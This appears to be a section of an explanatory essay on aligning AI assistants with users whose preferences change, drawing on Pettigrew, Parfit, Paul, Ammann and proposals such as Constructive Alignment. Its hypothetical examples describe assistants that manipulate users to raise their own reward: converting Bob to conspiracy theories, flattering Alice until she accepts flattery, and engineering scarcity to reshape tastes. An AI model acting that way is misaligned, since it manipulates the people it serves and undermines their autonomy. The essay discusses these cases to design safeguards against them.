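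Chatbot training has similar loops. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), repeatedly training a model on preferences between its own replies can make it oscillate or lose almost all variety, though some settings avoid both problems.

The loop can also go wrong when people's preferences never change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a reward model that developers keep refitting to ratings of the chatbot's latest replies. The chatbot moves towards replies the reward model overrates. The next reward model learns mostly from such replies, which can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. This is especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

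Their remedy is to make the chatbot account for how its replies will change the next reward model. In its simplest form, the correction lowers the score of a reply that the reward model currently overrates, because retraining should reveal the mistake. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a small language model, with another model standing in for the human raters and a third judging the results. Leaving out ties, the corrected chatbot beat the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons when the correction used the simulated raters' true preferences, and in 55% when the correction had to estimate the error from successive reward models.

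Foresight improves the target here because Gauthier and colleagues hold people's true preferences fixed, so a chatbot that looks ahead predicts that retraining will lower the scores of overrated replies. If its replies could also change what people want, foresight would again give it a reason to steer their preferences.

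## Is there a principled way to choose between earlier and later preferences?

Retraining can settle on preferences that the assistant helped to create, so a stable target may still be the wrong one. To tell whether it is, the developers need a way to rank what Alice wanted in January against what she wants in March. *Moral Change or Noise?* lists the obvious options: the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. It concludes that the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values.

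Philosophers have mostly asked this question about people choosing for themselves. It also arises when an assistant chooses for Alice, but in that case the assistant may have caused her preferences to change.

### Whether past desires still count

Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible. Past desires are the hardest to defend. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band but has now lost all interest in music and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Few people would tell her to join the band because she wanted that for longer.

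The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. The choice is sometimes easy, because many desires are meant to apply only while we still have them. Someone who wants to swim tonight usually wants to only if they still feel like it then. But Alice gave her January instruction because she expected to feel differently later.

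Pettigrew's Fernando is in a similar position. His pension scheme offers a binding option to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If Parfit is right, the retired Fernando will have no reason to honour the earlier wish, though the contract will hold him to it. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for disregarding past desires. Pettigrew also asks whether people can owe something to an earlier self whose sacrifices they benefit from. If March Alice enjoys good health because January Alice gave up burgers, she may owe it to her earlier self to give the January instruction some weight.

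Even if Parfit is right about people, his view is risky as a rule for assistants, because an assistant could end its duty to respect a wish by talking the user out of it. If it persuaded Alice to stop caring about her health, it would no longer have a duty to protect her health.

### Judging a life by the person who leads it

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and prefer being married if they don't. Whatever they choose, they will wish they had chosen otherwise. Bykvist argues that the only feelings that count are those you have about a life while you are leading it.

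Suppose that, once married, you would rate marriage 3 and single life 6. If you stayed single, you would rate single life 5 and marriage 7. Bykvist's rule excludes the 6 and the 7, because each is a rating of a life you would not be leading. That leaves 3 for marriage and 5 for single life, so under the rule you should stay single.

The rule gives a worse result for Bob. Except at the first step, when the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, it is the same as real-time reward, which favours converting him. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a view relies on the assessments of future selves, which is questionable if undue influence produced those assessments.

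A defender could fairly reply that Bykvist's theory is about which life is better for a person, and that converting Bob might be wrong even if it were better for him. But a developer who used the theory to set an assistant's target would then need a separate rule about what the assistant may do to people.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, recommends treating yourself in such cases as a collective of selves with different values. The collective's utility for an outcome $o$ is a weighted sum:

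$$U(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility function of one past, present or future self, and $w_i$ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. The person chooses the option with the highest expected $U$, given their present beliefs.

For Bob, let $w$ be the weight of his original self. Doing nothing scores 10 by the original Bob and −100 by the converted one, while showing conspiracy theories scores −100 and 100. The weighted score of each step is then

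$$10w-100(1-w)\quad\text{for doing nothing, and}\quad -100w+100(1-w)\quad\text{for showing the theories.}$$

Doing nothing is better when $110w>200(1-w)$, which means $w$ above about 65%. With equal weights, the system would convert him.

The 65% depends on treating one point of the converted Bob's scores as worth the same as one point of the original Bob's. Changing the scale of the converted Bob's scores moves the threshold:

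| Scale of the converted Bob's scores | Weight the original Bob needs |
|---|---|
| As given | 65% |
| Halved | 48% |
| Doubled | 78% |
| Both Bobs' scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 50% |

Under Bradley-Terry, Bob will practically never pick the lower-scored option whether the gap is 100 points or 200, so no realistic amount of data on his choices could show which row is right.

Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. The last row of the table follows the Zero-One Rule, which gives every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. The rule is simple, but it gives someone with a mild preference between two colours of paint the same stake as someone who would be miserable in a yellow house. Pettigrew also considers using the difference in value between two outcomes as a common unit. For example, if both Bobs would mind a week of toothache equally, the developers could use how much they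 mind it as the unit for both Bobs' other scores. They would still need a reason to believe that the toothache is equally bad for both.

The threshold also depends on whose preferences count. So far, the converted Bob's preferences have counted even in the history where the system leaves Bob alone and the converted Bob never exists. If a self's preferences count only in histories where that self comes to exist, inaction scores 10 per step, and the original Bob needs just 45% of the weight to prevent conversion. But the result then also depends on the zero point of the converted Bob's scores. As under real-time reward, subtracting 95 from both of his scores makes conversion worse than inaction, here at every weight.

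Carroll and colleagues also object that weights and utilities may not separate cleanly. When the original Bob gives conspiracy theories a utility of −100, he may already have considered how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. Adding a weight for his later self would then count this twice.

Philosophers such as James Griffin also doubt that a good life is a sum of good moments. A life that starts badly and ends well can seem better than one with the same moments in reverse. A trajectory utility can express this view, unlike a sum of separate scores for each moment.

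The weighted sum has a practical advantage over following present tastes alone. In the example of Alice's house, an assistant that served only her present tastes painted it yellow, then paid to repaint it white two years later. Suppose the assistant instead always gives weight $w$ to her present tastes and the rest to the other set. Two years in, repainting gains $8(4w-2)$ points over the remaining eight years and costs 10, so it is worthwhile only if $w$ is above about 81%. Giving her earlier tastes at least 19% of the weight therefore prevents the repainting. The assistant still chooses yellow at first because her present tastes get more than half the weight, and in other cases weights that shift with her tastes can produce plans that the assistant later abandons, a problem avoided by fixing the weight of each self.

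Aggregation therefore restores a single objective if somebody supplies the weights and the common scale. Developers would also have to prevent the assistant from influencing the weights. Pettigrew mentions the values a person holds for longest as one possible guide. If each self's weight depended on how long that self lasted, an assistant could give an easily pleased version of Alice more weight by bringing that version about sooner.

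### What an ideal version of the person would want

Another approach is to consider what a person would want under better conditions. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity, but it also makes sense for one person. January Alice and March Alice would both be imperfect guides to what an improved Alice would choose.

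This works well when their disagreement rests on a mistake. If Bob believes the theories only because he hasn't seen the evidence against them, a better-informed Bob won't want to see more of them, whichever Bob the developers start from. But March Alice may know exactly what burgers do to her health and care less about it. More information wouldn't resolve that disagreement, and the developers would get different extrapolated preferences depending on which Alice they started from.

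A defender can reply that improved versions of Alice might eventually agree if they reflected for long enough, but nobody has shown that they would. The order in which a person meets arguments and experiences may affect which preferences they end up with. January Alice and March Alice may also admire different people, so being "more like the person you wish to be" could mean something different for each.

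The developers would have to infer the improved preferences from real behaviour, so they would need to know which parts of that behaviour are errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. The same choices are consistent with people trying to satisfy their preferences and, absurdly, with people trying to frustrate them. To rule out the absurd explanation, developers have to make assumptions about human error, and any extrapolation will depend on those assumptions.

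The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets out the rule that her argument challenges. The value of an act $A$ is

$$V(A)=\sum_S p(S)\,U(AS)$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability of a state of the world and $U(AS)$ is the utility of performing the act in that state. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Before having the child, they can't fill in $U$ for parenthood.

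One reply is to treat the missing number as another uncertainty. If the experience of people like you suggests a 60% chance that you would give parenthood a utility of 8 and a 40% chance that you would give it −3, its expected utility is 3.6, which you can compare with the figure for a childless life. Pettigrew's book discusses this reply and Paul's answer, that a person who chooses this way relies on statistics about strangers and doesn't choose authentically.

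An assistant has less reason to worry about authenticity, because it always has to predict what someone else will value. It could learn the 60% and the 40% from other users. But both numbers come from people who are already parents, so using them assumes that the later self should judge. The reply addresses ignorance of the later self's utilities, but not how much weight they should get.

Paul's argument also makes the ideal judge harder to imagine. To know fully what both lives are like, a judge would need to have raised a child and also to have reached old age without one. Each experience would change how the judge saw the other. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit went further, claiming that big decisions of this kind have no rational basis, because the choice changes the values a person would use to make it.

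Idealisation would restore a single objective if the idealised versions of Alice agreed, but nobody could calculate it. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, it is the privileged reward of a cognitive state no real person can reach. Developers could use a limited version that corrects Alice's clear factual mistakes and otherwise leaves her preferences alone. That would help with Bob, but not with Alice in March if she has her facts right.

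### Sour grapes and wanting to want

Some philosophers look instead at how a preference changed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they unintentionally stop wanting what they can't have. If shops keep running out of the ingredients for Alice's favourite salads, she may come to think she never liked those salads much. An assistant that benefited from such a change could cause it by making salads hard to get, without arguing against them.

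A rule against counting adaptive preferences would discourage this. But adapting to circumstances is often sensible, as when someone who can no longer run comes to love swimming. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. The rule could also override many of the preferences people have. *Constructive Alignment* notes that, according to feminist and critical race scholars, unequal power shapes what people want from work and care and how much risk they accept, so an assistant that discounted all such preferences would overrule the people it was meant to protect.

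A gentler approach is to ask which preferences a person wants to have. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would help him do so. This second-order preference, a preference about his own preferences, gives him a reason to see more of her.

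Second-order preferences could separate Diana's case from Bob's, which the scores alone couldn't do. When she is tired, Diana may not want a nudge but may wish she were someone who wanted to exercise. Bob originally has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. A developer could ask people about such wishes before the assistant has influenced them. Their answers would be only as reliable as other answers about preferences, and many people have no settled view about which tastes they want to have.

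Asking people afterwards is a weaker test. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. The converted Bob would approve of his conversion, so the conversion passes this test. In 2022, Pettigrew proposed a stronger condition, that the person must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends that idea to long sequences of actions.

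Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows why later approval isn't enough to justify a choice, even without manipulation. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She would now much rather wait. But if she conceived now, she would probably love that particular child so much that she would be glad she hadn't waited. Most people would still tell her to wait.

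### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The AI researcher Nora Ammann also thinks it matters how a value changes. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that keeps people's values the same could therefore also fail, by preventing legitimate changes.

Ammann illustrates the distinction with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches a stream of recommended videos and gradually becomes obsessed. They all end up with the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy has to come from how they acquired it. Ammann's provisional standard is how far people direct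 the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard, Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's, which most resembles what happens to users of AI systems, falls somewhere in between.

The standard can also conflict with what someone wants. In January, Alice asked her assistant to stop her from changing course. If the assistant refuses to order her burgers in March, it restricts her freedom then, but if it orders them, it overrides a decision she made freely in January. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

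Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran's *Constructive Alignment* turns such ideas into conditions that a developer could in principle build in. It sets five constraints on how a system may pursue its estimate of a person's well-being:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's final preferences approve of what happened |
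| Bounded influence | The person stays close to how they would have developed under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | The person's factual beliefs don't become less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want |

Epistemic integrity protects Bob the most. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to him makes his beliefs less accurate, so the constraint forbids it. Nudging Diana to exercise needn't mislead her. The constraint therefore separates the two cases by whether the system misleads the user, which their scores don't measure, and the developers don't have to decide which hobby or political view is better.

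The constraint covers only factual mistakes, though. An assistant could make Alice dependent on praise without telling her anything false. In the version where the assistant soothes her worries about her health, the constraint would permit this if the worries were exaggerated and forbid it if they were accurate. That seems right, but the developers would have to know whether the worries were exaggerated.

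Inner coherence offers less protection. When Alice's appetite for burgers conflicts with her concern for her health, an assistant can reduce the conflict by weakening either one. If it weakens the concern until she eats burgers without guilt, her preferences are fully coherent.

Bounded influence measures the distance at time $t$ between the person's average preference state under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

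$$\Delta(t)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

The system has to keep every $\Delta(t)$ below one limit and their sum below another. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large effects. Suppose a feed pushes a political centrist far to the left or far to the right, each with probability one half. The average stays in the centre, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares probabilities instead, so it would detect the change. Developers could fix the formula by doing the same.

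Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each $\Delta(t)$ to control the speed of change, but as written it controls how far the person can ever be from the baseline. It allows a sudden jump within the limit but rules out a slow change that ends up beyond it. Under the limit on the sum, a lasting change counts for more the earlier it happens. If a tutor shifts a pupil's interest in mathematics by 0.1 on the first day of a year, the total is about 36. If the same shift happens with a week left, the total is 0.7.

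These details could be improved, and Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch. They acknowledge that each tolerance and baseline involves a choice about values. For example, staying close to a no-intervention baseline is a poor aim for someone whose addiction would worsen without intervention. The constraints also leave the original objective in place. They limit how the system may pursue Alice's well-being but don't determine how much of it comes from January's preferences and how much from March's.

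### When the standard changes too

Rules of this kind share a weakness, because people's views about legitimate influence can also change. Suppose the developers ask Alice in January which kinds of influence she accepts, and she rules out flattery. After two months with an assistant that compliments her, she now sees flattery as ordinary kindness.

If the assistant keeps to her January list, the list is a snapshot target and may hold her to a view she had good reason to give up. If it follows her March list and gains from flattery, it also gains from changing her mind about flattery. The developers could ask her for a rule about when she may revise the list, but the assistant could influence her view of that rule too.

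Carroll and colleagues describe a reply by the economist David George, who used second-order preferences to assess people's welfare. George argued that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that second-order preferences that do change can still serve as a standard as long as the two don't change together. This is a good reply for everyday tastes, because Alice can go from salads to burgers and back several times a year without changing her mind about what sort of influence is acceptable.

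Appealing to higher-order preferences helps less in the cases that cause most concern. A cult, for example, changes both what its members want and what they think about wanting it. Slower change in higher-order preferences makes them easier to learn, but a far-sighted system still has an incentive to influence them.

The regress does stop if the standard doesn't depend on Alice's attitudes at all. A theory doesn't become true because Bob starts to believe it, so epistemic integrity is harder to undermine than a rule based on his approval. The developers could also take their standards from other people, such as users whom the assistant hasn't influenced. But then Alice no longer has the final say about what counts as manipulating her.

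### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target, arguing that they aren't basic because people construct them from reasons and values. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A system with a narrow job would follow standards for that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

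This would change what developers ask the people who rate replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current practice confuses judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. Developers could ask Alice whether a reply misled her, or whether it respected an instruction she had given, instead of asking which of two replies she likes better.

Other institutions already choose between earlier and later wishes in this way. A later will normally replaces an earlier one if the person was of sound mind and not under undue pressure. A court doesn't have to work out how strongly the person felt each year or put the two wishes on a common scale. Alice's assistant could follow a similar rule, such as reminding her once of the January instruction and then ordering the burger if she still wants it, or enforcing the instruction for a period she chose in advance.

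One obvious and largely correct objection is that "be a good assistant" is as vague as "do what Alice wants". People will disagree about whether a good assistant refuses the burger, and the role seems to settle the question only after somebody has chosen an answer. But people can argue about a general rule before any particular case comes up, and the discussion can include people the assistant hasn't influenced. A rule can also be acceptable without being the best one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, since people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count.

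This approach is the furthest of the four from optimisation. The assistant would no longer maximise the satisfaction of Alice's preferences at any date, although it could still look for the cheapest burger or the fastest delivery within the rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent needn't have a single utility function, so they see no need to turn the norms into one. But developers may still train a system to follow norms by scoring its behaviour. If they learn those scores from people's judgements, the result is another reward model, and people's judgements about norms can drift too.

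*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems themselves cause some of this drift. When millions of people write with AI, honesty raises questions about authorship that hardly existed when developers trained the system. When AI systems trade in markets, the meaning of fairness shifts. The paper concludes that retraining on new preference data won't help, because people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

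The first part of this argument is plausible. *Constructive Alignment* cites research finding that AI tools improved individual creative work but made the results less diverse, and suggests that this reshapes shared standards of quality. The conclusion about retraining seems too strong. People who judge an AI-written letter today already live with AI writing, and their idea of honesty can reflect that. Retraining would fail to capture the change mainly if developers kept asking the old questions, such as whether a letter contains false statements, after people had begun to care who wrote it.

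So norms don't give developers a fixed target either, and developers still have to choose between an older norm and a newer one. However, norms are harder for the assistant to influence than a single user's preferences. It might change Alice's view of flattery in two months of conversation, but a public rule about flattery changes only when many people with different interests agree to revise it. That protection weakens if most of those people get their advice from the same assistant.
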